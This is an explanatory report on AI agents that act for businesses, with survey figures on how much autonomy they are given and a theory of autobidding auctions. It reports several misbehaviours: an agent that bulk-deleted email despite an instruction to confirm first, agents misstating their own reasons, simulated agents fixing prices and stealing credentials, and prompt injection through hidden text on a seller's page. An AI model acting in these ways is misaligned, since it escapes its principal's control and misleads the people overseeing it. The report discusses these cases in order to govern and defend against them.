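# AI agents that buy, sell and decide for businesses: advertising, trading, procurement, underwriting and customer service

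## What commercial AI agents do and how much they decide alone

Commercial AI agents are computer programs that buy, sell or make decisions for a business. They bid for advertising space, trade securities, order supplies, accept or turn down applicants for credit and insurance, and deal with customers. Software has traded shares and bid in advertising auctions for many years without a person approving each trade or bid. More recently, firms have begun to give similar powers to agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can break an instruction in ordinary English into steps.

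An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A commercial agent can spend money, make offers or decide cases. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, and the counterparty is the person, firm or other agent it deals with. The mandate is the recorded scope of what the agent may do, such as its spending cap, the sellers it may buy from and the date its authority ends. "Agent" and "principal" come from law, where they describe people, so they can mislead when applied to software. A principal can sue or dismiss a human agent who oversteps, but a program cannot be sued, so some person or firm has to bear the loss.

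The definition covers more than chatbots. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), similarly counts a system as an agent if it takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, whether or not it contains a language model. A program that only looks up information, such as the price of a flight, is an assistant. It would be an agent if it also booked the seat.

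### Three generations of software

The oldest agents follow fixed rules. A programmer writes a condition and an action (when fewer than three boxes remain, order ten more), and the program does only that. Such a rule can do damage in circumstances its author did not foresee, but anyone can read it afterwards and see why.

The next systems were each trained for one narrow task. A program learns from records of past auctions, trades or loans to estimate a quantity, such as the chance that a viewer will click on an ad or that a borrower will default. People choose the goal and the data, and the training process sets the numbers that turn an input into an estimate. Nobody can read those numbers the way they would read a rule. But the narrow task limits the kinds of mistakes a system can make. A bidding system can bid too much a million times, but it cannot write to a supplier.

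Language-model agents are less narrow. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The model receives a request together with its context, which may include standing instructions, a user's profile, notes from earlier sessions and documents from third parties. It then produces text, which may include a call to a tool that carries out an action, such as searching the web, querying a database or running a script. The result goes back into the context, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck. What such an agent can do therefore depends on the tools its owner connects, so a firm that adds a payment tool after testing has a different agent from the one it tested.

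Newer generations often sit on top of older ones. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, plans to keep OpenRTB, the existing format for bid messages, as a foundation and add protocols for language-model agents, according to NewscastStudio's *IAB Tech Lab releases roadmap to scale agentic advertising* (2026). IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?* lists plans for 2026 that include a registry of agents and open-source buyer and seller agents that companies can copy. A single campaign might then have a language model planning the budget, a trained system setting each bid and a fixed rule blocking any bid above a ceiling, so when money goes missing, it is important to find out which of the three failed.

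### Five kinds of work

IMDA, a Singapore regulator, has a framework for firms that deploy such agents. It says the risk of an agent's actions depends on their scope, whether they can be reversed and how autonomous the agent is. Speed also matters, because a person can't step in if the agent acts too fast.

| Sector | What the firm delegates | Usual pace | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Which advert to show, to whom, at what bid | Under a second | No refund for a bad bid that won; the next bid can change at once |
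| Trading | What to buy or sell, when, at what price | Fractions of a second to days | Trading back at the current price, unless the exchange cancels the deal |
| Procurement | Choice of supplier, terms, order, payment | Minutes to weeks | Cancellation or return, on the seller's terms |
| Underwriting | Whether to lend or insure, and at what price | Seconds to days | The firm can reopen a refusal; money already lent is harder to recall |
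| Customer service | Answers, bookings, returns, refunds | Seconds to minutes | Easy for a wrong answer nobody relied on, hard for a refund already paid |

Advertising is the extreme case for speed. Google's *Real-time Bidding*, a guide for programmers, describes the process. When somebody opens a web page with an empty advertising slot, Google sends bidders a message describing the slot. Each bidder's program decides whether the slot is worth having and replies with a bid and an advert, and the highest bid wins. Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a reply, depending on the format and auction type, and ignores anything later. No person can approve a bid in that time, so people set the goal and the budget, and the software calculates the bids. A single bad bid costs little, so the danger is that the software will make the same mistake repeatedly.

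Some trading programs only carry out a person's decision. For example, a fund manager decides to sell a large holding by the end of the day, and a program splits it into small orders. Other programs also choose the trades. A completed trade binds the counterparty, who may already have resold the shares. Exchanges cancel some obvious errors, but a firm cannot count on that. Regulators now also have to consider agents that invest for ordinary customers. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British finance, is most worried about agents that go beyond providing information and start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions at speed and scale.

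Procurement, the buying of what a firm needs to run, leaves more time for human approval. An agent may track stock levels, compare quotations, negotiate terms and match invoices to deliveries, and waiting an hour for a human signature seldom ruins an order. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, a commentary by lawyers, describes blanket bans on suppliers' use of AI agents as almost standard in large corporate buyers' contracts. It reasonably objects that such a ban also covers a supplier's internal stock-keeping agent that never touches the buyer's data.

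Underwriting means deciding whether to take on a risk and on what terms. For a small loan, a trained model may score the applicant in seconds, and a rule may then turn the score into an acceptance, a refusal or an interest rate. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, who may never learn of the error. British data protection law, as the DRCF describes it, requires meaningful human involvement where an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Insurers also use agents after underwriting, to handle claims. Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food.

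Customer service agents range from programs that answer questions to programs that pay out money. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) illustrates the difference with a retailer that is happy to let an agent check the status of an order but wants to assess separately a feature that starts a return or requests a refund. Evidence about one kind of system is a poor guide to the other. The DRCF cites a large study of customer support in which a generative AI assistant helped human staff solve 14 to 15 per cent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among less experienced staff. The study doesn't show how the same software would perform without staff.

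### Grades of human involvement

How much an agent decides alone is separate from how capable it is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as something developers choose. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on what an agent's tools allow it to do. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has little agency and high autonomy. A firm can therefore make an agent safer either by removing tools or by having people supervise it more, and removing tools takes up no one's attention.

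Businesses involve people in AI agents' decisions at roughly four levels. At the first level, the agent prepares each order and a person must approve it, which engineers call a human in the loop. At the second, small actions go through automatically, while larger or riskier ones wait for approval. At the third, the agent acts alone while a person watches and can stop it (a human on the loop). At the fourth, someone reads the log the next day or the next month. Earp-Thomas (2026), in *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, finds that online shopping still mostly requires explicit approval before payment, though some systems buy on their own once preset conditions are met, such as a price falling to a target.

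Published scales of agent autonomy differ, and they use some of the same labels for different things. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The agent is least autonomous when the human is an "operator". The DRCF cites their work but names its own levels after the software's role: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator, autonomous actor. Its "operator" is a program that completes a limited job, such as an expense claim, once someone has authorised it. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and called the two higher levels still largely theoretical. The Paypers reports that later that year the FCA described financial firms as moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them.

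Requiring human approval for each act is probably the safest form of oversight for a handful of large decisions. With hundreds of small ones, people stop reading and approve everything, which the DRCF calls consent fatigue. The usual solution is to require approval only at certain thresholds. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government's announcement of the IMDA framework, asks firms to define "significant checkpoints" at which a human must approve, and the DRCF suggests the point when payment details become necessary. Monitoring is too slow to stop one bid in a 100-millisecond auction, but it may well catch an hour of overspending. Review afterwards suits errors that the firm can still correct.

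It also matters whether a separate program enforces the approval check or the model is only told to follow it. Stewart Gloster and colleagues describe how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told an agent to "confirm before acting" on her email. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. Her only safeguard was a sentence in the model's context. A separate program that withheld the delete command until she pressed a button would not have depended on the model keeping track of that sentence.

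### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose a firm lets a language-model agent reorder printer paper. Under its mandate, the agent can spend up to $500 an order with three approved sellers until the end of the year, without anyone's approval. When the stock falls to two boxes, the office manager types "get ten more of the usual". The usual costs $42 a box, so the order should come to $420.

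The agent can misread the instruction. If it takes "ten more" to mean reams, and a box holds ten reams, one box arrives and the office soon runs out. If it takes "the usual" to mean the glossy paper that the design team bought last month at $49 a box, the order comes to $490, which is under the cap.

An agent that understands the request may still choose badly. It might buy the right paper at $48 from one approved seller when another sells it at $42, spending $480 in total without breaking any rule. Earp-Thomas considers a similar case, in which an agent misunderstands a preference and buys a more expensive product. The customer may call the charge unauthorised while the bank and the merchant regard it as a valid purchase through an agent, and either position can be defended.

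To buy from a seller's page, the agent has to read it, and the page can contain text that a human shopper wouldn't notice, such as an instruction to pick the premium bundle. This is called prompt injection. As the DRCF explains, someone hides commands in material that a language model processes, and the model cannot reliably tell them from its principal's own. A seller can also take the milder approach of arranging the page to suit an agent's goals, much as shops arrange shelves for people. Stewart Gloster and colleagues borrow the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The paper-buying agent has all three: the firm's payment details, the seller's page and the checkout.

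Agents can also make mistakes when they pay. An agent may send money to an account named on a forged invoice, or accept terms that turn one order into a monthly subscription. If the seller's site stalls and the agent sees no confirmation, it may order again. Two orders of $420 would cost $840, yet both would be within the mandate if it caps the size of each order but not the number of orders. The law firm Linklaters describes a larger hypothetical case, in which one agent misreads a promotion and several others then place large orders expecting a discount that does not exist.

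Earp-Thomas wants companies to keep auditable records of the mandate's scope, the action the agent took and the resulting transaction, so that someone can later find out what happened. Google's payment protocol for agents covers part of this with cryptographically signed mandates. The reason for a purchase is harder to recover. Linklaters warns that agents can misstate their own reasons, so a log of the pages the software opened and the commands it sent is more useful than the agent's explanation.

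A human approver who saw "1 box" or "glossy" on the screen could have caught the misreading. But she would not have seen the hidden text, and the duplicate order would have looked just like the first.

### What the evidence has to answer

Agents that act for businesses raise the same three questions whatever their budget. The first is whether people can oversee them. Stewart Gloster and colleagues expect agents that deal with one another to move at a speed and scale beyond human oversight, which is plausible for advertising but much less obviously true of procurement. The second is who answers for an agent's acts. The Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, tells firms in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Even so, the model's developer, the company that built the agent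 and the firm that deployed it may each blame another for the loss. The third is whether anyone can stop a failure before it spreads, when one agent's output is the next one's input or when many firms rent the same model.

The evidence on these questions includes surveys, theory and simulations. Surveys record how much authority managers say they have granted, but the software may do more or less than they think. Theoretical conclusions follow necessarily from their assumptions, for example that every bidder pursues a fixed goal under a budget, but they apply to a real auction only as far as those assumptions do. Simulations let researchers run one market thousands of times and change a single feature, but the researchers also invented the market. Mondaq notes that the most alarming conduct in the DRCF's paper, including price-fixing and the theft of credentials, comes from simulated conditions.

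Laboratory experiments in which language models shop or bargain show what particular models did under particular instructions, but developers replace their models within months. Field trials add real money and sellers with a financial stake, though they usually have small samples and little control over other factors. Trials run by the company that sells the agent call for extra caution. An audit can reveal that a lender rejects one group more often than another with similar finances, but finding out why may require access to the lender's system. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen, but they can't establish how often, because uneventful days go unreported and companies have reasons not to disclose failures. A court ruling settles who pays on one set of facts in one jurisdiction, sometimes long after the firm has replaced the software in dispute.

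## Surveys of how much authority agents are given

Most of the British financial firms that answered their regulators' latest survey have AI agents, which mainly advise the people who make the decisions. About half of the firms also let agents act within preset rules, but almost none let them act without restrictions. These self-reports give limited support to the claim that commerce now runs without a human in the loop.

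### The Bank of England and FCA survey

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of AI with the FCA, published on 26 October. The survey drew 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, and 86 per cent of respondents use AI. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions on agents. Of those, 80 per cent had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to do so within a year. A firm could report several degrees of autonomy, so the shares below add up to more than 100 per cent.

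| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone on some matters, with human approval for others | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The last row measures how much discretion agents have, not how many firms let agents act without a person's approval. An agent can have very little discretion and still act without approval. The agent that reorders printer paper, for example, would belong in the second row, though nobody approves its orders. Between 46 and 70 per cent of the firms have agents that can act in some way, depending on how far the groups overlap. The categories don't show how many of those agents must ask a person first.

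By contrast, the figure of 80 per cent in the first row probably overstates how many firms have agents. It includes software that only recommends a decision, which is an assistant by the definition given earlier.

The tasks are mostly modest. DIGIT reports that office productivity and coding agents were the most common. Sixteen per cent of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34 per cent either did so or planned to. No more than 9 per cent, or about nine firms, used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. The survey is therefore evidence against the claim that language-model agents have already taken over trading and underwriting.

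But the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents is a poor guide to the share of decisions those agents make. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems and 62 per cent of those that firms rated highly important. The percentage of firms would be the same whether the two with broadly autonomous agents were small brokers or two of the country's largest banks.

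The survey was also voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon told its clients, and a firm with no agents has less reason to complete a long questionnaire about them. In the extreme case where none of the 91 firms that skipped the full version had an agent, the share with agents would fall from 80 to 43 per cent of all respondents. Firms were also answering their own supervisors, which gave them a reason to describe their agents as tightly controlled. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) rightly cautions that the results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector.

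The 2026 figure for autonomy is not directly comparable with the one in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), because the earlier figure counts uses of AI and the later one counts firms. In 2024, 2 per cent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, and in 2026, 2 per cent of firms reported broadly autonomous agents. If 100 firms each had 50 uses of AI, one of which was fully autonomous, 2 per cent of uses would be autonomous but every firm would have an autonomous system. The rise in firms using AI, from 75 to 86 per cent, is also hard to interpret, because the regulators had 118 respondents in 2024 and both the mix of firms and the scope of the questions have changed since.

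### Why other surveys give higher figures

In surveys published in 2026, the share of financial firms using agents ranges from 30 to 80 per cent. The lowest figure comes from Hong Kong's securities regulator, which surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August. Six used agents and another five were running pilots, according to a Hong Kong news report, HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a figure of 41 per cent, from a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude and the software companies SAS and Microsoft. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, put the figure at 62 per cent in June. The highest figure, 80 per cent, is British.

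Some of this spread must come from differences in who answered. Much of it probably comes from differences in what respondents mean by "agent". One bank may use the word for any chatbot that can search its files, and another only for software that changes a customer's account.

"Autonomy" is even harder to compare across surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that 93 per cent of firms with agents gave them autonomy, while the British figure was 2 per cent. The two surveys may have measured much the same behaviour if the Alliance's respondents counted any power to act as autonomy. Firms with agents made up 62 per cent of those the Alliance surveyed, so those giving agents autonomy were 58 per cent of all the firms, which is within the British range of 46 to 70 per cent for firms whose agents can act at all.

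Beyond finance, the consultancy EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government with Oxford Economics. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21 per cent let them initiate financial transactions, and 19 per cent let them sign and execute contracts. These figures are much higher than the British regulators', and EY, which advises companies on AI, benefits if agents seem widespread. Nearly all of its respondents (99 per cent) had dealt with an agent error or near miss in the past year, so nearly all of them must already use agents. The 41 per cent is therefore a share of agent users, whereas the British figures include firms with no agents. Some of the agents that initiate payments may also need a person to release them.

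Even if the survey figures are much too high, many organisations have agents that can commit them to a contract. The contract figure is the closest of these to procurement, but it doesn't separate purchases from sales or other contracts.

Advertising auctions are too fast for anyone to approve individual bids, so a useful survey of advertisers would ask how often anyone checks the goal and budget the software works from.

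### Traders and the programs they already use

Human traders don't expect agents to replace them soon. Their reasons include the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), a report for the trade publication Risk.net. Traders know the work well, but they also have jobs to defend, so their forecast is weaker evidence than what their employers currently let agents do.

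For now, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Financial Times reporting.

A person does not necessarily approve every trade at such firms. Once a trader has decided to sell, an order-splitting program can place hundreds of orders without anyone checking each one. Most people in the business would say that this doesn't count as AI deciding a trade, though that depends on the definition. The 9 per cent ceiling for agents in the British survey would be surprisingly low if respondents had included such programs, though some of the banks and insurers in the sample may trade very little.

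A question about agents can leave out a lot of automated decision-making. In the 2024 survey, 55 per cent of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 17 per cent involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. So at least 38 per cent of uses combined automated decisions with some other kind of model. The most common kind was gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees and is a standard method for scoring borrowers. A lender that uses such a model to turn down applicants automatically could truthfully report that it has no agents.

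### What consumers say they would delegate

Agents that handle a customer's money also need the customer's permission. In the FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, Sheldon Mills predicts a shift from occasional decisions made by people to continuous, delegated services. According to the review, consumer demand "is already emerging" (quoted in PYMNTS, *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, 2026).

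Four in five less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, according to the FCA figures in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). But surveys that ask about both advice and transactions find that far fewer people would let AI make transactions for them than would use it for advice. Ingham (2026), in *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*, reports research by the polling company Attest in which three-quarters would hand over at least one financial task but few would let an assistant move their savings or trade their investments.

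Payments show the same drop. YouGov surveyed 2,184 British adults in November 2026 for GoCardless (2026), a payments company that has built a checkout for agents. In the previous three months 24 per cent had used an AI assistant to research a product, but only 13 per cent thought they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next year. *Black Friday*, a second GoCardless release from the same poll, reports that 37 per cent would want to approve every transaction if they set up an agent to pay.

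American consumers may be growing more cautious. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* found that between July and September 2026, 16 per cent were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20 per cent in the autumn of 2025. People are often wrong about what they will do with a product they haven't tried, and GoCardless expects take-up to rise once more such services exist. Its poll is more believable than this forecast, because the company has an obvious interest in predicting growth, yet the poll found little appetite for the product it sells.

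### Written policy and daily oversight

In the British survey, 94 per cent of firms reported firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, and 84 per cent had a central committee for AI governance or model risk. Human approval and review before launch were also common. Only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring after launch, and about as many reported periodic reviews. That is a serious gap for agents in particular, because a firm can connect new tools to an agent after launch.

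Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding for systems developed in-house, against 24 per cent for third-party ones. Legal 500 reports that 81 per cent relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms for their most important third-party systems. A human in the loop may therefore have little basis for rejecting such a system's recommendations.

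The banking survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft suggests a wider gap between policy and practice. Only 18 per cent of the banks surveyed had fully operational, embedded governance processes for AI. This is consistent with the 94 per cent in Britain, because it is far easier to have a policy than to have it working everywhere. SAS also sells software for closing the gap, which gives it a reason to emphasise the problem. But 92 per cent of the bankers said that at least one language model in their institution had been developed or was running outside formal governance. SAS's commercial interest is less likely to explain this result, because the answer reflects badly on the bankers who gave it. If a bank's own governance team has no record of a model, the manager who fills in a survey may well leave it out too.

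In the same survey, 42 per cent of banks had no defined kill switch, a control that shuts down a system when it crosses a preset boundary. In EY's sample, 65 per cent could halt an agent or revoke its access at once, but only 52 per cent monitored most or all of their agents live. Some organisations can therefore stop an agent but have no prompt way of learning that they should. Among organisations that lacked EY's full set of controls (monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents) and had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 62 per cent stopped every such action before it took effect. EY didn't measure severity, so any that got through could range from a misfiled document to a large payment.

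Some firms doubt that human approval of each action can last. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at meetings with the Bank in late 2025 wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has called a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

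Regulators who examine systems directly can find problems that a questionnaire misses, because a firm with poor oversight can still truthfully report that it has an AI policy. The Paypers reports that the FCA, in its 2026 testing work with firms, saw some add governance only after deployment and others fail to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

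## Auction theory and the record of automated advertising

Economists have proved that when every bidder in an advertising auction leaves its bids to software, the market can lose almost half the value it could have produced, even if each advertiser's program follows its instructions perfectly. There is less evidence on how these programs perform with real money, and much of it comes from companies that sell advertising.

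### From page load to payment

When someone opens a news article with an empty advertising slot, a company that sells space for publishers (a supply-side platform) sends a bid request to several companies that buy space for advertisers (demand-side platforms). Each impression, meaning one showing of one advert to one person, has its own auction, as *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) describes.

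One of the demand-side platforms works for a shoe shop. Its software checks that the shop's campaign covers this kind of page and still has money left. A trained model then estimates the chance that this viewer will buy. If a sale is worth $40 to the shop and the chance is one in 10,000, the impression is worth 0.4 cents. The shop wants at least $2 of sales for every $1 it spends on advertising, so a cautious program would bid 0.2 cents, or $2 per thousand impressions.

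Meanwhile, the seller's side may consult other companies, such as a fraud-detection firm or a data provider. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining ARTF*, this usually means sending another message over the public internet and waiting for the answer.

If the shop's bid is the highest, the price it pays depends on the auction's rule. Under a second-price rule, the shop pays the highest losing bid, for example 0.15 cents. Under a first-price rule, it pays its own bid of 0.2 cents. The advert appears while the page is still loading, and the demand-side platform bills the shop later. That platform and the supply-side platform each keep a fee, and the publisher receives the rest.

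### How autobidding turns a goal into a bid

The shop's owner never sees the 0.2 cents. She sets only a goal and some limits, an arrangement called autobidding. The oldest such product bids for as many clicks as possible within a daily budget, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the theory by 26 researchers at Google. Newer ones bid for sales or sign-ups at a target cost, or to reach a target return on spending.

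The standard model has two limits: a budget B and a required return τ (tau) on each dollar spent. For the shoe shop, τ is 2. Write v for the value of winning auction j, p for its price, and x for the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The software must

maximise Σ vⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B and Σ vⱼxⱼ ≥ τ Σ pⱼxⱼ.

Each limit has a shadow price, which is the extra value the advertiser would gain if the limit were slightly looser. Call the budget's shadow price λ and the return target's μ. A limit that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero. Adding both limits to the goal, each weighted by its shadow price, gives

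Σ xⱼ[vⱼ − λpⱼ + μ(vⱼ − τpⱼ)] + λB = Σ xⱼ[(1 + μ)vⱼ − (λ + μτ)pⱼ] + λB.

The last term is the same whatever the software buys. It should therefore win an auction whenever the square bracket is positive, which means whenever

pⱼ < vⱼ × (1 + μ)/(λ + μτ).

In a second-price auction, the price is the highest rival bid, which the software can't see in advance. It can still follow the rule by bidding the right-hand side, because it then wins when the rival bid is lower and loses when it is higher. The best bid is therefore the value times (1 + μ)/(λ + μτ), a multiplier that is the same for every auction in the campaign.

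Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, proved this for a wider family of limits. They also showed that such a formula is optimal only in a "truthful" auction, where a bidder who wants only profit does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. A second-price auction for a single slot is truthful, unlike a first-price auction.

The formula shows that the cautious bid of 0.2 cents was too low. If the budget never runs out, λ is zero and the multiplier becomes (1 + μ)/(μτ), which is always more than 1/τ. Impressions won cheaply lift the campaign's average return above the target, which lets the software buy others that would miss the target on their own.

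Nobody knows the right shadow prices in advance, because they depend on auctions that haven't happened yet. Software estimates them from past data and then corrects them. One simple method for keeping to a budget is to divide it by the expected number of auctions, so $100 spread over 100,000 auctions is a tenth of a cent each. If the last auction cost more than that, the program raises the shadow price a little and bids lower next time, and it does the opposite if the auction cost less.

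### How half the value can disappear

Now suppose every advertiser uses this software. Two advertisers, A and B, have no budget limit and a required return of τ = 1, so neither may spend more in total than the value it receives. Two slots are for sale in second-price auctions. The numbers below are simplified from an example in the 2019 paper.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 1.00 | 0.10 |
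| Value to B | 0 | 1.00 |
| A's bid (11 times its value) | 11.00 | 1.10 |
| B's bid (equal to its value) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Result | A wins and pays 0 | A wins and pays 1.00 |

A pays 1.00 for 1.10 of value, which is within its target. To take back slot 2, B would have to bid more than 1.10 and would pay 1.10 for something worth 1.00, which would violate its target. Neither program can do better by changing only its own bids, so this is an equilibrium. The total value is 1.10, but it would have been 2.00 if A had taken only slot 1 and B had taken slot 2.

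A's software paid 1.00 for a slot worth 0.10 and covered the loss with the surplus from slot 1, which it got for free. A would have kept a surplus of 1.00 instead of 0.10 if the software had stopped after slot 1, but nobody had set it to maximize profit.

The example gets worse as slot 2 becomes less valuable to A. If the slot is worth only 0.01 to A, A still wins it with a multiplier of 101, and the total falls to 1.01. The total can approach half the optimum but never fall below that. This bound is the main theorem of the 2019 paper, and *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) still calls it "foundational". Economists call the ratio between the best possible total and the worst equilibrium total the price of anarchy, which is 2 here.

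The floor exists because taking a slot from the advertiser who values it most is expensive. With a target of 1, the formula never makes B bid less than B's value, so whoever takes B's slot pays at least that much. Across the market, the winners therefore pay at least what their slots would have been worth to the advertisers they displaced. The winners' targets also prevent them from paying more than the value they receive. The displaced value therefore can't exceed the value the market produced, so the optimum can't exceed twice that amount.

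The better outcome is also an equilibrium in theory. If B doubles its bid to 2.00 and A uses a multiplier of 5, A bids 0.50 for slot 2, loses it and cannot afford to outbid B. But A has not reached its limit, because it gets slot 1 for free. Software that keeps raising bids until it reaches a limit would push A's bid for slot 2 past 1.00. B would then be paying more than the slot is worth and would have to withdraw. An advertiser in B's position would see its adverts stop running and find nothing wrong with its own settings.

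### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes each advertiser's values are correct. In a real auction, they are predictions, often from a model owned by the platform selling the space. If the model overestimates the chance of a sale, the theorem guarantees half of an overestimated total.

The theorem also defines value as "liquid welfare", which counts each advertiser's gains only up to the most it could pay given its budget and target. This measure leaves out the viewer's time and patience. According to the 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, the generalised second-price auction has no floor on the value it achieves once a model includes costs to users.

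The original proof concerns truthful auctions, but Google's ad exchange switched to first-price auctions in 2019. A single multiplier is no longer the best way to bid in first-price auctions, but the floor is still one half when every bidder has only a return target. It falls only slightly, to about 46 per cent, when some bidders maximise profit instead.

Another assumption is that advertisers state their real limits. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, let advertisers choose their settings strategically, knowing how the software will respond. If advertisers can declare a budget, any equilibrium in which each makes one fixed choice still delivers at least half of the best possible total value. If they can set only a return target or a value per click, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. I find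 this a better argument for budgets than the usual one, that they keep an advertiser from overspending, because it concerns the whole market.

Real programs also may not reach an equilibrium. The survey describes work in which three simple bidding programs adjust to one another in a permanent cycle. But other work it covers shows that when all the bidders use certain standard learning methods, the market still delivers at least half the optimum, even if the bids never settle. All of these models assume that each program pursues only its own advertiser's goal, so they leave out tacit collusion.

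### When the seller runs the buyer's agent

An autobidding program may belong to an independent company or to the platform that sells the advertising. A platform that supplies the program earns more when the program spends more. In the standard model, once every advertiser has reached either its budget or its return target, the seller's revenue equals the liquid welfare. If the return target is 1, the seller collects the full value of the adverts.

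The software can do this while meeting its target. Suppose the shoe shop's first $100 of advertising brings in $400 of sales, the next $100 brings in $150 and a third $100 brings in $50. Altogether, $300 has produced $600, exactly the required return of 2, but the last $100 lost $50 even before counting the cost of the shoes. The owner could catch this by checking what the most recent spending earned, because a campaign report that gives only the average return would show that the target was met.

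The same conflict affects the remedies for lost value. The survey reports that a seller can raise the guaranteed share of the optimum value by setting a minimum price for each bidder, based on an estimate of what the slot is worth to that bidder. If the estimates always lie between 80 and 100 per cent of the true value, the guarantee rises from half the optimum to about 83 per cent. In the two-slot example, A would have to pay at least 0.80 for slot 1. Both slots would then cost A 1.80, more than the 1.10 they are worth to it, so B would get slot 2 and the total value would be 2.00. The seller's revenue would rise from 1.00 to at least 1.60. An advertiser might reasonably prefer the less efficient auction, because the improvement depends on the seller knowing what the slots are worth to its customers and charging them accordingly.

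Platforms have a good argument for automation because a program can react at once when demand or competition changes. According to the Google survey, autobidding improves performance for this reason and many advertisers have adopted it, but the claim appears in the survey's introduction without figures. Adoption is weak evidence of better performance because some products give advertisers little choice. In Google's Universal App Campaigns, as described in the 2019 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, advertisers set a target cost per installation and did no targeting of their own.

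Software that looks for likely buyers will find many who were going to buy anyway, so counting every sale that follows an advert overstates the software's effect. A convincing test would randomly assign similar people to see the automated campaign's adverts or not, then compare how much each group buys.

### Following the money

An auditor who wants to know how much of the shop's money reached the publisher has to match records from every company in between. The shop's invoice shows what it paid, and the publisher's accounts show what it received, but neither shows who took the difference. Some companies, such as the European advertising technology firm Adform, sell software to both buyers and sellers. Adform had revenue of €103.4 million in 2025, 81.9 per cent of it from fees on the buying side (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*).

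Matching the payments would not show whether a person saw the advert. Invalid traffic consists of views and clicks that don't come from genuine viewers, such as those from programs imitating people. Autobidding is vulnerable to it because the formula may give every click the same value when a campaign maximises clicks within a budget. A program that clicks on everything then looks like an excellent audience, and the software will pay more to reach it. Sales are a safer goal than clicks or sign-ups, because a bot can fill in a form but seldom buys anything.

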